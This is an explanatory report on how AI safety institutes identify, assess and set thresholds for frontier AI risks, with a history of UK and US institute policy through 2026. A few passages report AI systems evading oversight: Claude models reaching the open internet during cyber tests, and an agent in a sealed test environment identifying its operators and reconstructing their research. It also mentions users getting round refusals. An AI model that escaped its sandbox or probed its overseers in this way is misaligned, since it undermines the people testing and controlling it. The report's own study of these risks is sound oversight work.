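# How AI safety institutes identify risks, assess them and set thresholds for frontier AI

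## What the three tasks are and how they differ

AI safety institutes are technical bodies that governments have set up since 2023 to test the most capable artificial intelligence models and study the harm they could do. Much of their work consists of three tasks. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. Risk assessment, as most policy documents use the phrase, means judging how likely that is and how bad it would be. Threshold setting means deciding in advance at what point somebody has to act, for instance by delaying a model's release or adding protections to it. People who write about AI policy use these terms loosely, and safety engineers in older industries use some of them in a different sense.

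### Models, tests and institutes

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write code and answer questions about chemistry. They match or exceed the most capable models in existence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the British government's definition once referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped "today's". The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model can fall behind it without becoming less dangerous.

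The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a model's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it can perform them in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model that fails a programming task when it is only given the question may succeed once it can run its own code, read the error message and try again.

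An evaluation is a test of a model. Some are standard sets of problems with automatic scoring. In others, experts spend days trying to make the model misbehave, or researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or limiting who gets access. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and a user may find wording that gets it to do so. Safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of work by independent experts. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do, rather than what it will do for an ordinary customer, therefore prefer to test it with the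 safeguards off.

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) describes an AI safety institute as a specialised, state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI systems, researches safety, and passes information between government, industry and universities. These institutes generally have no regulatory power, though this varies by jurisdiction. Most of them test a company's unreleased models by agreement with the company.

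The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025), and it has since become CAISSI. This report calls it "the US centre" throughout. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently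 supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards for testing.

### Identification as a part of assessment

The most widely applicable vocabulary for these three tasks comes from *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), usually called ISO 31000. It covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. ISO offers it only as guidance and rules out its use for certification.

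In ISO's scheme "risk assessment" is the name of a whole with three steps in it:

1. Risk identification finds, recognises and describes risks. The fuller definition in ISO's vocabulary, which AKIT's *risk identification*, an entry in an Estonian lexicon of information security, reproduces, covers the sources of a risk, the events that might follow, their causes and their possible consequences. The people doing it may draw on historical data, theory, expert opinion and the needs of those with a stake in the result.
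2. Risk analysis works out the nature of a risk and, where possible, its level. It takes in the likelihood of events, the size of their consequences, how well existing safeguards work, and how much confidence the analyst has in the answer.
3. Risk evaluation compares the result of the analysis with criteria that the organisation has already established. The organisation may then decide to do nothing further, to consider ways of reducing the risk, to keep existing safeguards going, to study the matter more, or to reconsider what it was trying to achieve.

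Identification is therefore part of assessment. An institute that has listed risks has begun to assess them, and it must have identified any risk it claims to have assessed.

Two of ISO's terms can be confusing when applied to AI. ISO uses "evaluation" to mean a comparison with criteria, while nearly everyone in AI uses it to mean a test of a model. ISO also defines "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes positive effects. Koessler and colleagues use a narrower definition from product safety, the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, which suits a body whose job is to protect the public. The table gives the usage for the rest of this report.

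| What somebody does | ISO 31000 | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and describes what could cause harm | Risk identification | Risk identification |
| Judges how likely and how severe it is | Risk analysis | Risk estimation |
| Holds the estimate against criteria | Risk evaluation | Comparison with the criteria |
| All of the above | Risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Tests a model | No special term | Evaluation |

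Policy documents tend to list identification and assessment as successive tasks. The usual wording is "identify, assess and manage", which the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 also used. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "identify, evaluate, and mitigate". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) otherwise follows ISO's steps closely, but even it refers at one point to risks being "identified, assessed, and mitigated".

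In lists like these, "assess" mostly means "estimate", and often just "test a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, pairs threat modelling (working out who might attack or misuse a system, and how) with identifying vulnerabilities, and capability evaluations with assessing dangerous behaviour. The "Risk Assessment" chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has headings that range from evaluations of systems to impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction. It is often unclear where the comparison with criteria belongs, and some writers would put it under "assess" and others under "manage".

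This loose usage is mostly harmless because readers can tell from context what a writer means, but it causes problems when a test result is treated as a risk assessment. Benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A score describes a model under test conditions, while the risk also depends on who would use the model, what they could already do without it, and what defences they would face.

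### Why setting a threshold is a separate task

A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a specified action must be taken. For decades, aviation regulators have specified how probable a catastrophic failure may be per hour of flight. For frontier models, the threshold may instead be based on what a model can do or how much computation was used to train it.

A threshold is one form of what ISO calls risk criteria. In ISO's process, an organisation defines these criteria while settling the scope of the exercise, before it starts looking for risks, and applies them in the last step of the assessment. Different people may therefore set the criteria and apply them. An institute may test a model against a threshold that the developer wrote alone, or help write a threshold for a danger that the institute never tests for.

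In practice the tasks don't follow a strict order, because nobody can set a threshold for a risk they haven't thought of. Koessler and colleagues advise deciding which risk scenarios a threshold should cover before deciding how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar problem with setting objectives, which depend on findings from risk identification and analysis, even though those steps are supposed to come later. ISO also acknowledges that the process is often presented as a sequence but is iterative in practice.

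For frontier models, the work is best understood as happening at two levels. Researchers first study a danger in general, such as how AI of any kind might help with cyber-attacks, and learn enough to propose a threshold. Evaluators then assess a particular model against that threshold. The only requirement on the order is that the threshold is set before anyone sees the results for the model it will apply to.

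The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for setting thresholds in advance. Defences against the gravest kinds of misuse may take a long time to prepare, so a developer needs to know beforehand what will trigger them, and without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc. Koessler and colleagues add that setting thresholds in advance helps prevent motivated reasoning about what level of risk is acceptable. A company that has just spent a fortune on training a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable.

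The deeper difference between estimation and threshold setting is that the size of a risk is a question of fact, while how much risk to accept is a question of value. The size of a risk may be very hard to determine, but better evidence should bring experts who disagree about it closer together. Setting a threshold requires somebody to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Two people could therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a company should release a model.

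An institute's technical staff are experts on how large a risk is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO advises that risk criteria should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources, which works well enough for a firm risking its own money. With a frontier model, the company decides but the public bears much of the harm, so it is far from obvious whose values the criteria should reflect.

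The separation between fact and value is not perfect either. Estimating severity requires choosing what to count, and an estimate in deaths will rank dangers differently from an estimate in money. Many developers also have to choose a baseline, because they estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If each new model's baseline is the model before it, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising, a pattern that Ziosi and colleagues liken to the frog in slowly heating water. No test result can determine which baseline is right, so the choice is a value judgement, and it is hidden when an estimate is given without its baseline.

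### One model and one worry

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model and an institute fears that it will help criminals carry out cyber-attacks. Identification would produce a risk scenario, which describes a chain of events. A gang with modest technical skill asks the model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software. The model writes a program that exploits the flaw, guides the gang through the hospital's network and helps it lock the patient records for ransom. The scenario also includes the obstacles to the attack, such as the model's refusals and the hospital's monitoring and backups. Estimation would produce a judgement of how much more often such attacks would succeed with the model than with the tools the gang already has, how much harm they would do, and how sure the analysts are. Threshold setting would produce a rule, written before any of the tests, that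 if the model can take an unskilled user all the way from an unknown flaw to control of a network, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place and independent testers have tried to break them.

The assessment of this model ends when somebody compares the findings with that sentence. Often the findings will not give a clear yes or no. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices to develop biological weapons. They added the safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models could give this help. If a threshold covers only the clear cases, developers have to decide what to do about unclear ones as they arise, under commercial pressure, which is what a threshold is meant to avoid.

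### How each task goes wrong

Identification fails when a risk is left off the list. The institute in the example thought about criminals. If it never considered that the model might break into other people's systems by itself while doing an ordinary job, no one would test for that, no threshold would cover it, and the finished assessment would still look complete. This failure is the hardest to notice because the later steps cover only the risks on the list. It is also likely. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that the methods for doing so are immature where a model's capabilities depend on how users prompt it and what tools they connect it to.

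An institute's mandate can also leave gaps in the risks it identifies. NIST directs the US centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That is a defensible use of a small staff, but it leaves others to look for risks that can't yet be demonstrated.

When estimation fails, a risk has been identified but its size is misjudged. The model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes its score too high, or the testers may have given up too early, which makes it too low. The estimate may also rely on a safeguard that a determined user can bypass. ISO warns that safeguards do not always have the effect people assume and that analysts' biases and assumptions affect their findings. It asks analysts to document these influences and report them to decision-makers. Overestimating a risk can also do harm, by keeping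 a useful model from being released or by occupying scarce safety staff for months with the wrong danger.

A threshold can fail because it is set in the wrong place. The threshold in the example concerns unskilled users, so it would let through a model that does little for beginners but makes experienced gangs much faster. Capability thresholds are prone to this error because they use capability as a proxy for harm. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds often leave out the surrounding circumstances, such as which attackers are active and what they want.

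The other failure is to set or change a threshold after the result is known. Suppose the model does take a beginner through the whole attack, and the company then announces that the real danger starts only with better-defended networks. The company could be right, and thresholds should be open to correction. ISO expects organisations to keep their criteria under review and amend them where necessary. But outsiders cannot tell a correction from an excuse unless the company publishes its thresholds with dates and gives reasons for each change that do not depend on the model being assessed.

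A firm threshold also shifts pressure onto the risk estimate, which can still be changed. Koessler and colleagues count the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. A firm threshold is much less useful when the only people estimating the risk are those who want the model to pass.

After a serious attack, these failures all look the same from outside, and investigators can tell them apart only from the written record. It should show whether the scenario was on the list of risks, what the risk estimate was, and what threshold applied on the day testing began. It might also show that nobody made a mistake, because setting any threshold above zero risk means accepting that some harm may happen. For the same reason, a year without an attack after a release is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

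## What governments have asked of the institutes since 2023

The request for thresholds written down in advance dates from shortly before the institutes were created. Before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. In October 2023 it also issued a guide for readers of those policies. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine sets of practices, from protecting models against theft to marking AI-generated material. The first set, "responsible capability scaling", combines risk identification, estimation and threshold setting in a single procedure.

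### The British guide of October 2023

A developer following the procedure would look for all plausible and consequential risks from its model, including severe ones that are unlikely. It would do some of this before training starts, because a dangerous model that is never released can still cause harm if somebody steals it. It would then name an outcome it considers unacceptable, such as a significant increase in cyber-attacks or fraud. Nobody can observe that outcome before release, so the developer would also translate it into specific results for testers to look for. The wording should be precise enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached the threshold.

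For each threshold, the developer would commit to particular safeguards and prepare to pause if they were not ready. Once the safeguards were in place, it would assess the remaining risk (the "residual risk"), because the planned safeguards might prove too weak.

The officials also considered the danger that a model might overshoot a threshold before safeguards were in place. They suggested adding a lower buffer threshold that triggers action early. In the example of the ransomware gang, the main threshold might be the ability to take over a hospital's whole network without help, and the buffer might be the ability to take over a small office's network.

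The officials themselves raised the main objection to this scheme. They thought it unlikely that anyone could define tests reliable enough to detect every identified risk, because the science was so young. They therefore advised developers to consider other evidence too, including expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour found in exploratory work. This is sensible, but it weakens the requirement that observers should agree, because two people can easily agree on whether a model finished a task and still disagree about how much an odd result matters.

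The UK government offered the guide as a potential menu for a very small number of companies and stated that it was not mandatory policy. The government's own role was modest. Companies would identify the risks, estimate them and set the thresholds, consulting governments and others about the thresholds. They would tell the relevant authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, once they had assessed the residual risk.

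The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The institute's stated goal, according to a later eWeek article, was to "explore all the risks" of AI, which put almost no limit on the risks it could be expected to identify.

### What countries and companies promised in Seoul

Thresholds became an international matter at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's press release of the next day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had not already published frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models would do so before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that the companies' task was to set thresholds of risk beyond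 which they would not release their models. Countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe".

On Donelan's account, a company does not release a model that crosses the company's own threshold. The countries' threshold instead marks the level at which a risk would be severe if nobody took any measures against it. A company could still release a model well past that level, provided that safeguards had brought the risk down. The ministers promised thresholds but did not specify what a government or an institute would have to do when a model reached one.

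In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The press release overstated this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement does not use the phrase "shared thresholds", and the ministers undertook only to try to have proposals ready.

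The ministers were more specific about the dangers. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. Their examples did not include cyber-attacks, which British officials had used to illustrate a threshold seven months earlier and which have since become one of the institutes' main concerns. The ministers did not present their list as complete.

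They also listed what an assessor might consider, and the list goes well beyond capability testing. It covers a model's capabilities and limitations, its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), how well its safeguards resist attack, how people may foreseeably use and misuse it, its reach, and the larger system it becomes part of.

Governments remained responsible for identifying the thresholds, in partnership with others, and gave the institutes a smaller role. Governments would work through the institutes, or similar bodies, to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

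China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministerial statement. The companies that signed the separate commitments came from China, the US, Europe and the Middle East, so at least one Chinese developer had promised to publish a safety framework while its government stayed out of the work on common thresholds.

### Six qualities of a risk assessment

Six months later the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and issued a short text on method. The *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), dated 20 November, says that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These six qualities are general enough for anyone to accept, but each becomes more demanding when an institute tries to apply it.

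An assessment is actionable if its result can directly inform a decision about safeguards. The members give the example of a risk estimate compared with tolerance levels or thresholds, and they note that an organisation can define its tolerance in advance. Before testing the model in the ransomware example, an institute would therefore need to know which findings would lead to which measures. If it reported only that the model had completed six of the ten steps in an attack, nobody could tell from that whether to delay the release. The members accept that an institute may concentrate on some kinds of risk, and they suggest choosing them by severity, likelihood and society's ability to withstand the harm.

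Transparency means disclosing methods and results as far as possible, with exceptions for safety, privacy and commercial interests. In a cyber test, an institute could publish how it built the target network and how often the model broke in, but withhold the attack code. Before a model is released, the commercial exception may cover nearly everything.

A comprehensive assessment has to draw on several methods and connect its findings to real-world harm, including harm that arises only when very many people use a system. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes adds that the estimates should be falsifiable. An institute that expects a model to make ransomware attacks more common would have to state roughly how much more common, and over what period, so that later figures could prove it wrong. The members also want assessors to consider how advanced AI might help with large global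 problems, which would make benefits part of the assessment, before any decision about release.

By "multistakeholder", the members mean that people from companies, universities, civil society and government, including people whom the harm might directly affect, help carry out the assessment and interpret it. For the hospital scenario, this would bring in the staff who run hospital networks, and perhaps patients' groups, alongside computer scientists. Such broad involvement conflicts with the way most institutes obtain models. A developer that shares an unreleased model with a few government testers under a confidential agreement will probably not want more people to discuss the results before launch.

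An iterative assessment takes place at regular intervals during development and before release, and continues after release using information about newly discovered flaws and misuse. Assessors need access to the unfinished model for the early rounds, and for the later ones they need records of how people are using it, most of which the developer holds.

Reproducibility requires enough documentation for an independent evaluator to repeat the work and check it. For a frontier model, that means recording the exact version, the prompts, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the computing budget, since changing any of these can alter the result. The evaluator would also need access to the same version of the model, which depends on the developer.

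Each member can conduct, apply and adapt its own risk assessments and make its own trade-offs between risk and benefit. The members set no common level of risk tolerance, list of dangers or minimum set of tests, and they say only that their work may involve joint risk assessments. Two institutes could satisfy all six requirements and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one government accepts more risk than the other.

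Technical bodies had good reason to stop there, because how much risk to accept is a value judgment. But the French summit was less than three months away, and a statement about method brought ministers no closer to the proposals they had hoped to have by then.

### What became of the shared thresholds

Neither the Paris summit of February 2025 nor the India summit of February 2026 appears to have produced a shared threshold. The OECD and UK AISI held a workshop in Paris on how to set thresholds, but a workshop cannot bind governments. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that in September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI. He would probably have mentioned a shared threshold if governments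 had already agreed on one.

Companies made more progress than governments on their side of the Seoul arrangement. By 2025 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was publishing advice on how to write thresholds into company frameworks. As a result, the thresholds that institutes now compare test results with are more likely to come from a developer than from any group of governments.

The institutes have had more success in sharing tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of them set up with British help. They report that several national institutes, as well as independent evaluators in the US, use Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI developed. Institutes that run their tests on the same software can at least compare scores, even if they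 disagree about which scores are alarming.

The Network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its joint work, since the members have gone on to publish papers on testing practice. It also leaves out the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

### New names and changed remits

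The British change came first. Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor as technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse. It also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, eWeek reported.

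This mainly affected risk identification. An institute that had set out in 2023 to explore all the risks now had a list of subjects, with some removed and others added. The added risks are easier to estimate in one respect. Fraud and child abuse happen every day, so analysts can compare records from before and after a model's release, whereas they have very few biological attacks to learn from. An excluded harm, such as unfair treatment by an automated system, will not appear in the institute's assessments however common it becomes, so readers need to know that it was out of scope.

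The remit kept some of its original breadth. In a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government said the institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. It also said ministers had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. So the remit still covered the risk that a model could escape human control, which the Seoul ministers had named.

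Critics saw the change as more than a shift in emphasis. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now argued that such use itself threatens national security, because the systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. If that is right, an institute that works closely with the defence establishment would have the uncomfortable task of assessing its own partner's uses of AI.

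The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Besides focusing on demonstrable risks, it would have several duties related to competition between states: assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversary systems, and representing the US abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

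CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The duties that NIST now lists for the centre are nearly the same as those Lutnick listed, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither list includes setting thresholds or advising on how much risk is acceptable. The centre's staff are to measure capabilities and vulnerabilities and help industry write voluntary standards, while others must decide how to act on the measurements.

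The centre's circumstances have changed more than its duties. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

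The same article, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reports that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. A separate article, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, gives the claim some support. It says the news site The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

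People disagree about whether such a move would help or harm the centre's assessments. Some told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected to the administration's framing of model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Other critics feared that officials might soften or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Proximity to decision-makers makes it more likely that somebody will act on an assessment, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that the estimate of risk came before the decision. Because no reports are published, they cannot check.

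The centre did publish a draft for public comment on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It covers how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the means they had before. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. The draft gives guidance on method and does not replace the reports on individual models that Congress had asked about.

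### What the institutes can compel

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The US centre does the same. Edwards reported that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and NIST describes both the agreements and the testing under them as voluntary.

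The EU, by contrast, gave its AI Office the power to demand information from developers. The office is part of the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce these demands with fines.

The lack of compulsory powers matters most for unreleased closed models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model without permission, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. In 2026 the US centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer of a closed model decides whether an institute gets it before release, in which version and for how long. The Associated Press article compares this with car safety in the US, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. No AI safety institute does all three for frontier models.

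In October 2026, UK AISI set out plans to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. UK AISI said it was acting because capabilities had outpaced several risk management practices, and dangers were now emerging while models were still in development. This supports earlier access to models, which UK AISI depends on developers to grant.

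The voluntary arrangement has some merit. Developers have lent the institutes unreleased models, some without safeguards, whereas a company that saw the institute as an enforcer might have handed over only what the law required. But a voluntary agreement lasts only while both sides want it, and in September 2026 it became clear that a third party could also interfere.

### The dispute over British access to American models

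Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. It had not given UK AISI the model to test, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the company had given access to comparable organisations in the US. Henry de Zoete, director of UK AISI, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had received the model. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it had not lost access to every developer's models at that point.

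On 22 September both companies launched further models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked them not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official defended it to Politico by saying "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies for confirmation but had received none when it published.

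On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the British government early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

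De Zoete's letter establishes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and Narayan's statement establishes that the institute had access to new models by 12 October. The evidence for the White House request is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources, but an official was willing to defend the policy, so it is hard to doubt that something of the kind existed.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic held back its model. LBC attributes the decision to the White House. British officials quoted in the Financial Times had blamed a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report, says the company gave the institute no explanation. The official's remark that the policy covered every new frontier model is consistent with LBC's account but does not prove it.

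If a new model might be able to break into government networks, the government of the country where it was built has reason to want to see it first. A request to wait for an American review is also milder than a permanent ban. But the wait can make British testing less useful. If the American review finishes just before launch, the British testers get a model that is already reaching customers, and any safeguards they recommend come late. They may not get access to a model like Mythos 5.1 even after launch, because it goes only to approved partners.

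The order of review also gave the weaker institution the larger role. NDTV Profit describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading companies' models, while its American counterpart then had no permanent head. A spokesperson for UK AISI told ITPro that the risks cross national borders and that no country can tackle them alone. An institute without access to new models can still study a danger in general and propose thresholds for it, but it cannot compare a particular model with a threshold in time to delay the release.

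Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who put the interruption at 17 days, conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They propose that it should also research neglected subjects, such as how to identify and trace AI agents, and help British firms become trusted AI testers, which an accreditation body could then certify. Helping firms in this way would go beyond its present remit, and they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

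On 1 December the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber-attack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it without human help in just over five hours. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating closely. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show how the models would fare against an alert security team. The institute nonetheless described its findings as a lower bound, because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

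The institute reported that the models solved Zero Energy the first time it used the test, which makes it harder to attach a threshold to such a test. Evaluators who need to know whether the next model is more dangerous than these two will have to build a harder test, and they cannot count on having another five months.

Burnham had said the day before that the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI. He promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and hoped for a global agreement. This would need support from the US, whose president has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, and from China, which did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul.

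## Identifying risks

Risk identification produces a written list of risk scenarios and a record of what the analysts left out. Three official texts from 2025 describe how to draw up such a list for frontier models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drafted by the US centre, offers developers voluntary guidelines. A "dual-use foundation model" is roughly a frontier model that people could use to cause serious harm. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) explains how the institute chooses the risks it studies.

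The EU and American documents were written for developers, while UK AISI's describes its own work, but the steps for identifying risks are much the same. Analysts gather possible harms, describe the model and the setting in which people will use it, write scenarios, rank them, and record what is missing.

### Gathering candidate harms

Under the EU Code, a developer must start by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues suggest drawing on research literature, open web sources, competing models, the training data, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts, and consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. The developer must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and from bodies it endorses for this purpose.

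Each of these sources can miss risks. Research papers lag behind the newest models, and incident records include only what somebody noticed and reported. Experts know the dangers in their own field but may miss those that fall between fields. People affected by a harm sometimes know about it before any expert does, so there are practical as well as democratic reasons to consult them.

Some of the search for risks has to happen before the model exists. NIST advises developers to study "proxy models", models already in use with capabilities similar to those they expect from the new one. Developers would examine how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for harmful tasks and how well its safeguards work, then adjust for the expected differences between the proxy and the new model. This method works poorly for dangers that appear only above a certain level of capability, because no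 proxy will have shown them. NIST also suggests that outside experts might experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model, which would partly address this weakness.

Institutes can also use national security information, which most developers lack. In October 2024 UK AISI argued that evaluators inside the state are uniquely able to bring this information into their tests. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyber-attacks, and with the Home Office and the police on crime. A chemist employed by a developer can judge whether a model's instructions would work, but may not know whether anybody is trying to follow them, as an intelligence officer might.

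Incident records include public collections and developers' private files. *Incident 1633* (2026), in the public AI Incident Database, describes a British cyber test that went wrong in July 2026. Private files hold much more detail. After four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet during cyber tests, Anthropic searched the transcripts of past tests for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but the search would miss dangers that don't involve signs of internet access. Claude might also share the blind spots of the Claude models it was reviewing.

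Open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a model does rather than score it on a fixed task, is the best way to find dangers that nobody has thought of. The EU Code requires developers who follow it to do such testing, to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's capabilities. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent (a program in which a model carries out a many-step task by itself) inside a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An ordinary test of programming or chemistry skill would not have revealed this.

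Samwald and colleagues place open-ended testing under risk analysis, which comes after identification in their procedure. But a new behaviour that testers discover is a candidate risk, and somebody needs to add it to the list of identified risks even if the identification stage has ended.

### Describing the model and its setting

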